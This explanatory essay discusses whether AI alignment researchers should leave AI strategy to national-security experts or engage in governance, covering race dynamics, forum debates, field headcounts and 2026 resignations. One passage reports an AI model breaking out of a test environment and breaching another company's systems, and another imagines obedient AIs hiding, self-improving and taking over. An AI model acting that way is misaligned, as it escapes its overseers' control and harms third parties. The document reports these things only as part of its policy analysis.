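# Should alignment researchers leave AI strategy to national-security experts or engage with governance themselves?

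## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Most alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits. Many chose the field because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which could have political as well as technical causes. A company might skip safety tests to beat a competitor, and a government might let it do so to beat another government. Alignment researchers disagree about how much they should work on these political causes. Some would stay with the technical problem and leave laws, treaties and military competition to people trained in those subjects. Others advise governments, help draft rules, sign open letters or take government jobs.

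In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown is ever needed. Alignment experiments cannot settle whether a slowdown would be wise or whether a rival country would join it. Whether the signatories were speaking within their competence depends on which question one has in mind.

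### Three questions

One question is whether an AI system does what its operators intend. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano narrowed this question by defining a system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This property is usually called intent alignment. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who goes out to buy apples in the mistaken belief that the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill. The definition also doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good, so a system operated by a dictator would be intent-aligned if it tried to do what the dictator wanted.

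AI governance concerns who may build and direct such systems, and under what rules. The term covers the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that decide how people build and use AI, and the work of shaping them. A recent dispute shows how much governance differs from intent alignment. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. A perfectly obedient model would not have settled the dispute, because the parties disagreed about which orders the military should be free to give.

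AI strategy is reasoning about how states, companies and other actors will compete or cooperate over AI, and what to do about it. A central concern is race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to cut safety work in order not to fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this in terms of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each most wants to race while the other slows down, followed by both slowing down, then both racing, and lastly slowing down alone. Racing is the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow down together. The Pacing the Frontier statement, reproduced in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes both countries and companies as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down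 alone. A promise to slow down helps only if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

States might respond to this pressure in several ways. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sketch four:

- Countries jointly build the means to halt advanced AI development, and eventually use them.
- The US government races to develop advanced AI itself and to control everyone else's.
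- Governments leave private companies largely alone, much as they did when the two were writing.
- Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and the threat keeps everyone slow.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt and think that each of the alternatives carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

The terms overlap more than these definitions suggest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists a definition of "AI strategy research" and one of the field of "AI governance" that are nearly identical. Both describe the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Another definition of strategy includes choosing which research problems to prioritize. So someone who tells alignment researchers to leave strategy alone could mean nuclear-style deterrence or, on a very literal reading, their own research plans. The dispute is about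 strategy in the narrower sense of rivalry between states and companies.

Solving intent alignment would leave the other two questions open. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, makes this point in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He imagines a growing number of people who each own an obedient, very capable AI system and could order it to hide, improve itself and take over before someone else's does. Herd knows of good arguments that this need not happen, but still finds it frighteningly likely.

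### Who works on them

Alignment researchers mostly have backgrounds in machine learning, computer science or mathematics. Those at AI companies can also study systems that nobody outside has seen, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that, together with a released one, broke out of a test environment in 2026 and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But they have little authority. They can choose their projects, argue with their managers, and resign, but they cannot impose rules on a competing company. They also do not normally see classified intelligence about foreign projects.

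Governance researchers come from law, economics, political science, philosophy and, in some cases, computer science. They and the advocates they work with can draft laws but cannot pass them. Even legislators may have limited power over AI companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to work together on a framework for pacing development, rather than requiring it by law.

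Defence and intelligence officials have the secret information, and they share the legal power with the political leaders above them. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration used that power with few published rules, as Nolan describes. Two Anthropic models went offline for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But such officials have little attention to spare. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national-security leaders seldom choose their priorities. The September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an administration's plans.

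Chorev and Predd, who published their essay in *Foreign Affairs*, are both at RAND, a research institute with a long history of work for the US military. Strategists at RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and similar institutes study deterrence, military technology and arms control, and many have served in government. Some now write about the technical question too. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (2026) examines what alignment problems mean for national security. Others have broadened their idea of who counts as a strategic actor, as in *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which includes the private companies that build the models. Analysts at these institutes advise but do not make the decisions, so leaving strategy to them is different from leaving it to the people who decide. Writers on the subject do not always make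 this distinction.

### Four claims about what researchers should do

The case for leaving strategy to others consists of four claims that people often confuse, but they can be separated with an example. Suppose a national-security official asks an alignment researcher at an AI company whether the government should try to slow a rival state's AI project, perhaps through tighter export controls on chips, an offer of mutual limits, or sabotage.

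Parts of the official's question are technical. Barnett and Scher ask, for example, how long a country would need to build an AI data centre or to reach a given level of capability from various starting points. They also ask whether sabotage would provoke escalation, which is a question about governments. They judge that a world where countries threaten each other with sabotage carries a high risk of war and a medium risk that humans lose control of AI.

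Specialisation is the view that alignment researchers should spend most of their time on technical work because others are better placed to do strategy. If an official asks a researcher about strategy, she refers the official to someone who studies export controls or deterrence, then goes back to her experiments. She may well have a firm opinion about a rival AI project, but she doesn't spend her working week on such questions.

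Deference is about what a researcher believes. If she thinks sabotage would be safe, but experienced strategists think it would start a war, deferring means adopting their estimate, roughly as a patient adopts a doctor's. She can still spend half her week on policy, or tell an official what the strategists think.

A norm of keeping quiet about competition applies to what she says in public. She could work out a detailed view and give it to the official in private, but she would not publish an essay on the need to slow the rival down, because it might help persuade readers in both countries that they were in a race. Some early writers on AI risk avoided the subject for this kind of reason, as Andrew Critch recalls in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021).

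Under handover, the researcher gives officials only technical estimates, such as how much computing power the rival's project probably needs or how quickly an interrupted training run could resume. National-security strategists then decide what to do. If they choose sabotage, she does not contest it or organise her colleagues against it. This goes well beyond accepting that governments, not company scientists, have the legal power to order such things, because she could accept that power and still argue about its use.

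A researcher can accept one of these claims and reject another. She might specialise without deferring, because she thinks the strategists are wrong but has no time to say so. Or she might defer without keeping quiet, and publicise what the strategists believe. The claims also need different evidence. A finding that alignment researchers forecast wars badly would support deference, but it would be almost no evidence about whether their silence calms a rivalry.

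Few people argue in print that alignment researchers should leave strategy entirely to national-security experts. Milder claims are common, mostly in forum posts and comments. Under Critch's post, one commenter says they work on alignment because they may have something intelligent to say about it, whereas they have "nothing intelligent to say" about how people will use AI in a competitive world. The same commenter thinks both problems need work now. Another has chosen to specialise and to leave problems involving many parties to others, "except when they ask for advice". Those others are academic governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the commenter is not proposing a handover to the military.

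Herd is harder to classify because he engaged directly with government to express a kind of deference. On strategies for coordinating many powerful AI systems, he writes that "this isn't really my area". But in *Seth Herd's Shortform* he describes sending a government committee his opinions on government control of AI. He did not know what the government should do, so his main recommendation was that policy should include forming groups competent to think the matter through.

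Writers who want a larger role for the security establishment also don't propose handing AI strategy over to it. In *Would it be good or bad for the US military*, a forum discussion, one commenter guesses that more national-security engagement with AI risk would be good, and hopes that officials will read alignment papers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls on the military profession to advise policymakers, which amounts to asking for a say in strategy. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* uses the firmest language, calling superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) "inescapably a matter of national security". It summarises the strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), whose first author, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI safety researcher working on strategy himself.

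### Forms of direct engagement

Supporters of direct engagement think alignment researchers should themselves advise, draft policy, campaign or take government posts. These activities place quite different demands on a person, and someone who objects to one may accept another.

Giving technical advice is the least demanding way for alignment researchers to engage with governance. For example, a researcher might explain to an official whether outsiders could detect a large training run. Researchers could still do this if they left strategy to national-security experts.

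Technical AI governance is technical work that supports governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from alignment research by its aim, because it does not try to make AI systems safer directly. It can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between rules, or make a rule enforceable. The open problems include verifying where chips are, checking what computations they are running, and giving outside auditors access to a model. These problems matter for the official's question about the rival state, because an offer of mutual limits achieves little if neither side can check the other. A researcher can build the check without deciding whether the government should make the offer. Reuel and colleagues also take no position on which governance proposals are desirable. They warn that hardware built to monitor AI development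 could also be used to spy on legitimate users, and that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

A government post gives a researcher some of the authority that company researchers lack, and perhaps access to classified information. But she works under somebody else's direction and loses much of her freedom to speak in public. Christiano took such a post in 2024, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

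Campaigning means pressing in public for a particular outcome. TechRadar describes a letter in which nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. Pacing the Frontier, which had 1,324 signatures by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August, was more cautious. Its signatories campaigned in large part for more technical AI governance, and did not ask any company to slow down now.

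In comments under Critch's post, Christiano made a further distinction that applies to all of these activities, between thinking about how conflict affects everyone's chances of getting what they all want and trying to shift the balance of power between the parties. He thought the alignment community did a lot of the first and had traditionally avoided the second. He was sympathetic to both, but thought the altruistic case for doing more was stronger for the study of conflict. Critch replied that people who dislike power struggles tend to stop thinking about them too.

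## What norms decide who works on which problem?

Critch's remark about people who dislike power struggles was part of a longer complaint. He made it in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The post also discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Critch reported that he could more easily interest ordinary AI researchers than alignment researchers in conflicts among many AI systems and their many owners. Some readers had told him privately that if such careful thinkers ignored the topic, it probably didn't matter. Critch thought the careful thinkers were biased, and he tried to work out why.

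### Why the early field kept away from politics

Part of the avoidance was deliberate. For a time, the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI. Influential writers around it avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared that companies and governments would start to worry about the answer and fight over it. In a remark that Critch quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, called the resulting vague sense of common purpose among early researchers "a fragile equilibrium, one that I had to fight to support" whenever somebody asked to whom a friendly AI would be friendly. Yudkowsky held Elon Musk a little responsible for destroying it, though he allowed that the common purpose might never have mattered in practice.

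Critch didn't know whether the silence had ever helped, but he argued that it was pointless by 2021 because the US and Chinese governments had already declared AI important, and being tactful on a forum would not change their minds. One commenter was harsher and thought it had been obvious since 1995 that competition would shape how AI turned out.

When Critch raised the risk of human extinction as a graduate student, from about 2010 to 2013, other students would ask who gets to decide how safe an AI should be. The question almost always led the conversation away from extinction, so he learned to resist people who asked it. By 2015 he had changed his mind, and he began to meet the same resistance in others, even though the original reason for it no longer held.

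LessWrong's best-known advice about politics was similar. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, from February 2007, Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped people to treat political argument as a fight for survival, so once they know their side, they defend all of its arguments and attack all of the enemy's. He suggested that anyone who needs a political example to teach clear thinking should take one from the distant past.

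Yudkowsky wrote that he did not want his readers to be apolitical, and Critch quotes that line. Critch worried that, as a side effect of the essay, readers who doubt their own composure may avoid politics altogether and get worse at it for lack of practice, and that a forum full of such readers will attract more of them. He found 32 posts that cited the essay and had scores of at least 32. This shows that the essay was popular, but not that anyone stopped thinking about Congress, and Critch himself labelled this part of his post "observation + speculation". Another LessWrong user thought the taboo was odd for a forum whose members discussed machines that might take over the world, since every serving politician would presumably lose income and status to such a machine, which made political controversy hard to avoid.

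Research habits mattered too. MIRI's 2015 technical agenda dealt with one AI system that serves one person or group. Mathematicians routinely start with the simplest nontrivial case, and Critch did not object to that. But prominent AI researchers were then dismissing the whole subject, and Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Critch speculates that MIRI's friends got so used to defending the simple problem that they forgot it was only a starting point. A commenter replied that no special explanation is needed, because harder problems attract fewer researchers in every field.

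In the comments, Critch attributed the dislike of power struggles to a fear of being manipulated, which he thought probably affected many people. Those who have this fear see manipulation in any attempt to shift power.

The bias that these causes are meant to explain may not exist. One commenter, who was enthusiastic about research on cooperation, thought people disagreed with Critch mainly over specific claims about which work achieves more, rather than from a general aversion to politics. Critch's post cannot rule this out. His most reliable evidence is his own and Yudkowsky's testimony about why they kept quiet, which concerns a small group of people at a time when few others were discussing the subject.

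### Studying conflict and shifting power

Christiano's reply distinguished studying how conflict works from trying to shift the balance of power. He thought most of Critch's causes explained why people avoid doing politics, but few explained why they would avoid studying it. He guessed that fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, concerned situations with several AI systems. He put the share at 10 to 20% for the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, counting work such as game theory among AIs and designs that reduce the risk of failed bargains. He also thought these communities were nearly as interested in governance as in technical alignment.

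Christiano insisted on the distinction for a practical reason. He wrote that outside his own community, people face heavy social pressure to turn conversations about alignment into conversations about who should have power. In his experience, arguments over power derailed discussions of alignment perhaps ten times as often as the study of conflict did. He was content for others to argue about power, but he wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need substantial investment. In 2022 he gave a longer defense of keeping to technical work.

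Critch accepted the comparison with ordinary AI researchers but said it missed his point. He was comparing the alignment community with the people who will shape the future, most of whom are very skilled at shifting the balance of power. He thought his community mostly disdained that skill. He was more confident that this weakness existed than he was about its causes.

Christiano's percentages are rough guesses, but they are a fair answer to anyone who thinks the field ignored conflict. They are little guide to researchers' political skill, because much of what he counted concerns bargaining between AI systems, and a researcher could be expert in that without knowing how a Senate committee works. Critch gives no evidence that alignment researchers are worse at power struggles than political professionals, although it would be surprising if they weren't. If they are worse, it isn't obvious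 whether they should practise or leave power struggles to somebody else.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, has since made arguments that support both men's positions. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argues that outsiders judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, whatever its supporters intend. He lists examples of backlash against AI safety, including criticism of its billionaire donors and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. This supports Christiano's caution, because it means that even a well-meant attempt to shift power provokes opposition.

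Ngo's later essay, *What just happened?* (2026), supports Critch's view. Ngo describes a community with an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" that gave leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. When he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's recollection, in an essay that is very critical of his former colleagues. Still, downvoting a post to protect relations with a company involves political judgement, so "avoiding politics" does not quite describe what Ngo did.

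### Counting people and posts

Recent headcount estimates make it easier to check Christiano's impression that his community cared almost as much about governance as about technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. For 2022, he had estimated 300 and 100. McAleese listed organisations and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

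McAleese's totals are probably too low. A commenter noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time and had used a simpler method, which gives each organisation its current size from the day it opened. That method also makes his growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff less reliable, because they depend heavily on when organisations opened and hardly at all on when they hired. His finding that the two groups were roughly equal in size in 2025 is more believable than these growth rates.

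The line between the groups is also blurry. McAleese's technical list includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, all of which test AI models. These 100 people are about a sixth of the technical total, and much of their work would count as technical AI governance. MIRI is on both lists, as a research group that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that opened the same year.

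In 2025, an advocate in Washington went through the public websites of US organisations and found 202.5 full-time equivalents in AI governance research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by job title, so a policy analyst counted as a researcher and a communications director as an advocate. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and his own staff of ten. Many researchers also talk to officials, but the ratio was still almost three to one when he assumed that each spends a tenth of the week doing so and is half as effective as a professional advocate.

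He concluded that many researchers should become advocates, because research helps only if somebody presents it to a decision-maker. He had a stake in that conclusion, since most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund his group. He also kept his list of names private, though his count is plausible. Whether the ratio is wrong depends on whether advocates already have proposals worth presenting, which the count doesn't measure.

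Attention to governance is harder to measure than staff numbers. In 2025, a LessWrong post asked why the forum paid so little attention to governance and outreach. A commenter who thought it paid plenty classified a sample of posts with the "AI" tag, and judged 34% clearly relevant to governance and another 12% possibly relevant. The original poster went through the same list by title and got 12 to 15%. The gap comes mostly from definitions, since the commenter included anything with a bearing on policy, such as a news digest that usually discusses it. The sample was also small. The original poster's 15% was five posts, which implies a total of about 33.

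One commenter replied to the complaint by blaming LessWrong's standards of conversation. The commenter argued that users there expect each other to tell the truth even when it does harm, while politics requires some deception or at least leaving out awkward facts. Others disagreed and thought that blunt honesty works well on politicians. If the first commenter is right, people with political talent will work elsewhere, and a count of forum posts won't reflect their work.

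### Career advice and the bottleneck

Much of the advice that alignment researchers receive depends on which part of the problem is holding up the rest. Ngo, who favored AI policy careers, and Ben Pace, who opposed them, argued about this at a public event in 2018. Each tried to find the belief that, if it changed, would change his mind about such careers. They didn't succeed that day but kept talking, and Ngo summarized their progress in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (2018). He admits giving his own side more space, though Pace approved the summary as broadly accurate. Pace had spent 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career.

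Pace thought that a few extreme successes account for most of the good that small groups do, so talented people should try unusual plans that will probably fail but might succeed enormously. He considered policy a poor place to find such plans or to learn to think that way. Ngo replied that extreme success often changes little. For example, if Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have. He also thought that an unusual goal doesn't require unusual methods. He argued that governments had driven the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet, and that people who want to reduce the risk from AI could try to influence governments in the ways other movements had.

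This stemmed from a disagreement about probabilities. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, which had perhaps an even chance of happening. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement one well if somebody found it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a good outcome requires both a solution and its careful use, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. Somebody like Ngo might give the solution 80% and careful use 50%, for a total of 40%. Ten more percentage points on careful use would raise the total by eight points, while ten more on the solution would raise it by five. Somebody like Pace might give the solution 20% and careful use 80%. Ten more points on the solution would then add eight to the total, while ten more on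 careful use would add only two. Given his own numbers, each would be right to choose the career he favours. The calculation leaves out how hard it is to gain the ten points in either case, which is what the argument about unusual plans was really about.

Ngo's case has held up only in part. He expected AI to cause political and economic shocks "in a few decades", after which governments would panic and turn to advisers who had spent those decades preparing. The shocks have come much sooner, so the advisers have had less time to prepare. A commenter on the debate used figures for 2011 and 2012 to estimate that 1% of American federal lobbying amounted to about 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year, which he thought was far more than AI policy advocates could then use. The Washington count included fewer than half that many advocates of any kind.

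People also commonly consider how many others already work in each field. When a writer on an effective altruism forum urged more people to take up technical safety research, a policy practitioner objected that someone able to do either might do more good as the 25th person in applied policy than as the 200th in technical work. The practitioner wasn't confident in the figure of 25, which excluded academic strategy research because most of it isn't meant for policymakers. The writer accepted the objection and softened the post, but still thought it easier to try technical research first and switch to policy later than the reverse. This gives someone who can't decide a reason to start with technical work even if policy matters as much, and people who start there may well stay.

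The practitioner also defended a division of labour, saying that in more than three years of policy work, being able to tell useful safety research from useless had never helped much, and that they could ask three to five trusted people if they ever needed to know. This arrangement depends on technical people being willing to answer such questions.

### Training, money and prestige

Researchers who decide to switch fields need training. In the 2025 argument on LessWrong, one commenter who favoured a treaty against superintelligence blamed the shortage of people in governance partly on a lack of training. Beyond the introductory courses, he could name only four programmes, one of which took about ten people at a time. More programmes have since become available. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November, lists technical research programmes and policy programmes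 in separate sections. Recent additions include a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. But because the two kinds of programme are separate, most applicants still have to choose between technical research and policy before they have tried either.

Donors also influence what researchers work on, since a researcher can rarely take a job that nobody will pay for. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, one donor favored policy, citing a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research won't finish before superintelligence arrives. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a later survey of the field, listed talking to policymakers and writing legislation among its top four project ideas.

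Much larger sums have since gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and by then committees on the safety side had become a major source of campaign money. That money pays for campaigning, so little of it is likely to reach a machine-learning researcher who wants to spend a year on treaty verification.

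In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He thinks many people in the field want to "pull some lever that feels important" and then favour arguments that let them. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project from around 2021 that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined because of this argument, and the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If Ngo is right, a researcher who follows the advice to stick to technical alignment can still end up speeding up the AI race, because employers have a say in what counts as alignment.

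In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says it was a significant mistake to accept a more recent job offer without thinking harder about how joining might go wrong. He adds that people in his community are averse to thinking about how incentives and power skew their judgement. Critch made a similar point in 2021.

### Employers, and Bengio's call to leave them

Employers also affect what a researcher can say. American government employees are not supposed to advocate particular policies, so the Washington count left them out. Company staff are less restricted, but Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there. Ngo grants that people very rarely criticise their own employer in public, but thinks a leader of the field should have been willing to.

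In the autumn of 2026 some people got around this restraint by resigning. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A few weeks earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Earlier resignations had come with similar warnings, but this time, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. So the norm against criticising one's employer had weakened, at least at Anthropic.

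In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He tells them he once assumed that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it, because this let him carry on with research he loved. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

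Bengio quotes Coxon as saying that those who stay accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own work as safe as they can, even if they think there is a decent chance that everything spirals out of control. This is a bleak version of specialisation because it rests on the belief that nothing a researcher does could affect the race, rather than on confidence that strategists are handling it well.

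Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, and the alternative he describes to these people is mainly technical, although he engages in politics himself and had briefed the UN Security Council the week before. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He tells his readers that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you", so he is recruiting as well as advising. A researcher could do what he asks without spending any more time on governance.

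In the same season, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which tests companies' systems from outside. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. At METR he would still do technical work, but its purpose would be to hold the companies to account.

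## Why would an alignment researcher leave strategy to others?

Neither Bengio nor Benton was asking researchers to become strategists. Habit and funding partly explain why many alignment researchers would be content to stay with technical work, but some also think that other people are better at strategy, or that strategy would take too much attention away from alignment. Others fear that telling governments how powerful AI could become would start a military programme. That is a reason to stay silent, but it is also a reason not to hand strategy to the security establishment.

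### Comparative advantage

A commenter on Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* who had "nothing intelligent to say" about AI in a competitive world was choosing how to divide the work. The commenter expected AI systems to end up with opaque, unstable and distorted goals unless somebody prevented it, and thought neither this problem nor the competitive one was close to being solved.

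Economists call the general principle comparative advantage. Two people produce more in total when each does the work that requires them to give up the least other work. Suppose that in a week an alignment researcher can produce ten units of technical work or four of policy work, and a strategist can produce one unit of technical work or five of policy work. For each unit of policy work, the researcher gives up 2.5 units of technical work and the strategist gives up only 0.2. If both split their weeks evenly, they produce 5.5 technical units and 4.5 policy units. If the researcher does only technical work and the strategist does only policy work, they produce more of both, with ten technical units and five policy units.

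This argument holds even if the researcher is better at policy than the strategist. Suppose she could write eight units of policy a week, well above his output. Each unit would still take time she could have used to produce 1.25 units of technical work, so he should still write it.

But real policy work depends on technical facts, such as whether an inspector could detect a breach of an agreement. Suppose instead that the strategist's policy work is worthless unless the researcher briefs him first, which takes half a day of each person's five-day week. Her own policy work needs no briefing because she already knows the facts.

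| Arrangement | Technical work | Useful policy work, if the strategist needs no briefing | Useful policy work, if he needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split the week evenly, without a briefing | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Complete separation | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Separation, apart from a half-day briefing | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Complete separation now produces no useful policy. The briefing takes a half-day in which the researcher could have done one unit of technical work, but it makes 4.5 units of policy possible. If she had spent that half-day writing policy herself, she would have produced 0.4 of a unit. So she does better to brief strategists while still spending most of the week on technical work. Writing the policy herself would work as well only if briefings took up roughly half the week.

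The example leaves out the most disputed quantity, how much a unit of each kind of work is worth. The strategist can supply at most five units of policy. If the world needs more, the researcher must supply the rest, giving up two and a half technical units for each. Anyone who thinks a unit of policy is worth more than that should tell her to switch fields. Critch has a reason to value the technical work less. He has argued that companies have a commercial incentive to make one AI system obey one customer, so they will solve this part of the problem anyway. The commenter knew this argument and remained pessimistic.

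The other specialist in that thread would advise governance researchers if asked, but a strategist who misunderstands the technology may not know there is anything to ask about.

The researcher also needs information from the other side. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* disputes the belief that technical safety work inevitably helps humanity. It argues that where ideas end up and how people apply them matter, and encourages technical staff to form explicit models of how others will use their results. WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is a fair example of what can happen when they don't. Some of the researcher's ten units may be worthless or even harmful if she hasn't asked who will use them. Asking requires some reading and perhaps a few awkward conversations with managers, but not a career in policy.

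A specialist also trusts that somebody competent is handling the other half of the problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when one estimate put the field at 300 full-time technical researchers, warned against that sort of trust: "There's no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day." The piece was about alignment and called for far more effort on it, which is a reason to do technical work. But a researcher who assumes that experts somewhere have a good plan for the AI race could be making the same mistake.

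### Protecting attention

In a 2022 comment, Christiano gave reasons for staying technical that have little to do with who is better suited to which work. He agreed that the interaction between AI and existing conflicts is very important for policy, and that AI might shift the balance of power in harmful ways. But he thought the balance of power was a somewhat less important problem than alignment and would probably get much more attention by default. He added that technical work is central to alignment, while its effect on the balance of power is incidental and hard to predict.

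He worried that blurring the line between alignment and neighbouring concerns would favour topics with more "natural social gravity". In a research meeting about whether a training method makes a model deceptive, for example, somebody might ask which government will control the model. Everyone present could give an opinion on that without having read the paper, and the discussion could take up the rest of the meeting. He had described this social pressure to Critch, and it had left him protective of places where people can just focus on alignment.

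He suggested modest rules for himself. He would try to have reasonable views on other problems and defer when he didn't know what he was talking about. He would feel comfortable "staying in my lane", although this would make lots of people unhappy. He would also be clear about his priorities with people deciding where to work, even if that caused some conflict. These rules amount to specialisation with some deference, and they don't require researchers to keep quiet about strategy or to give security officials the last word. Even his later government post was in AI safety, so he arguably kept to his specialty there too.

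He had plenty of doubts about the argument. The worry about blurring made him ambivalent about engaging with neighbouring topics, but didn't convince him that doing so was clearly harmful. He wouldn't have been surprised if people on the other side felt the opposite pressure, and he granted that on LessWrong the pressure already ran that way. He thought he might have been unwise to cite, half approvingly, Yudkowsky's phrase for this kind of distraction, "the last derail". The situation was also much better than it had been a few years earlier, and he expected it to keep improving as the technical problems became clearer.

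Christiano was not convinced that concern about who ends up with power plays a major part in how humanity solves hard problems set by nature. The writer he was debating offered nuclear weapons and the space race as counterexamples. In both, rivalry drew some of the best technical people to hard problems, and many ended up working on questions far from the politics that had brought them in. Concern about power might do the same for AI, because questions such as what AI systems are actually doing have large technical parts. On this view, alignment researchers should try to steer some of that attention towards their own problems instead of shutting it out.

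The field's growth since then is mildly reassuring. By McAleese's rough estimates, the number of technical staff kept rising even as policy and advocacy grew faster. If governance had been drawing people away from alignment, that number should have stalled. But headcounts don't show what people talk about at work, and nobody knows how fast alignment would have grown if fewer people had gone into policy.

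This is mainly an argument for keeping some teams, meetings and forums technical. It has less to do with how individuals spend their time. A researcher who advises a legislature does little harm to a separate meeting about training methods.

### Knowledge and authority

Alignment researchers lack the classified intelligence and legal authority that officials have, and most lack strategists' training in deterrence and arms control.

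One reader of Critch's post searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", the hotlines, advance notices and similar steps that rival states use to reassure each other. Of the five mentions, two were the reader's own, from 2011 and 2017, and two were incidental. The fifth led to a paper on AI and international stability by the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The reader took some comfort from this evidence that competent people were working on the subject, but also noticed that the paper used the abbreviation for "testing and evaluation" 31 times and that Horowitz and Scharre seemed to want such testing in treaties. Strategists who want to write testing into treaties will need people who know how to test an AI system.

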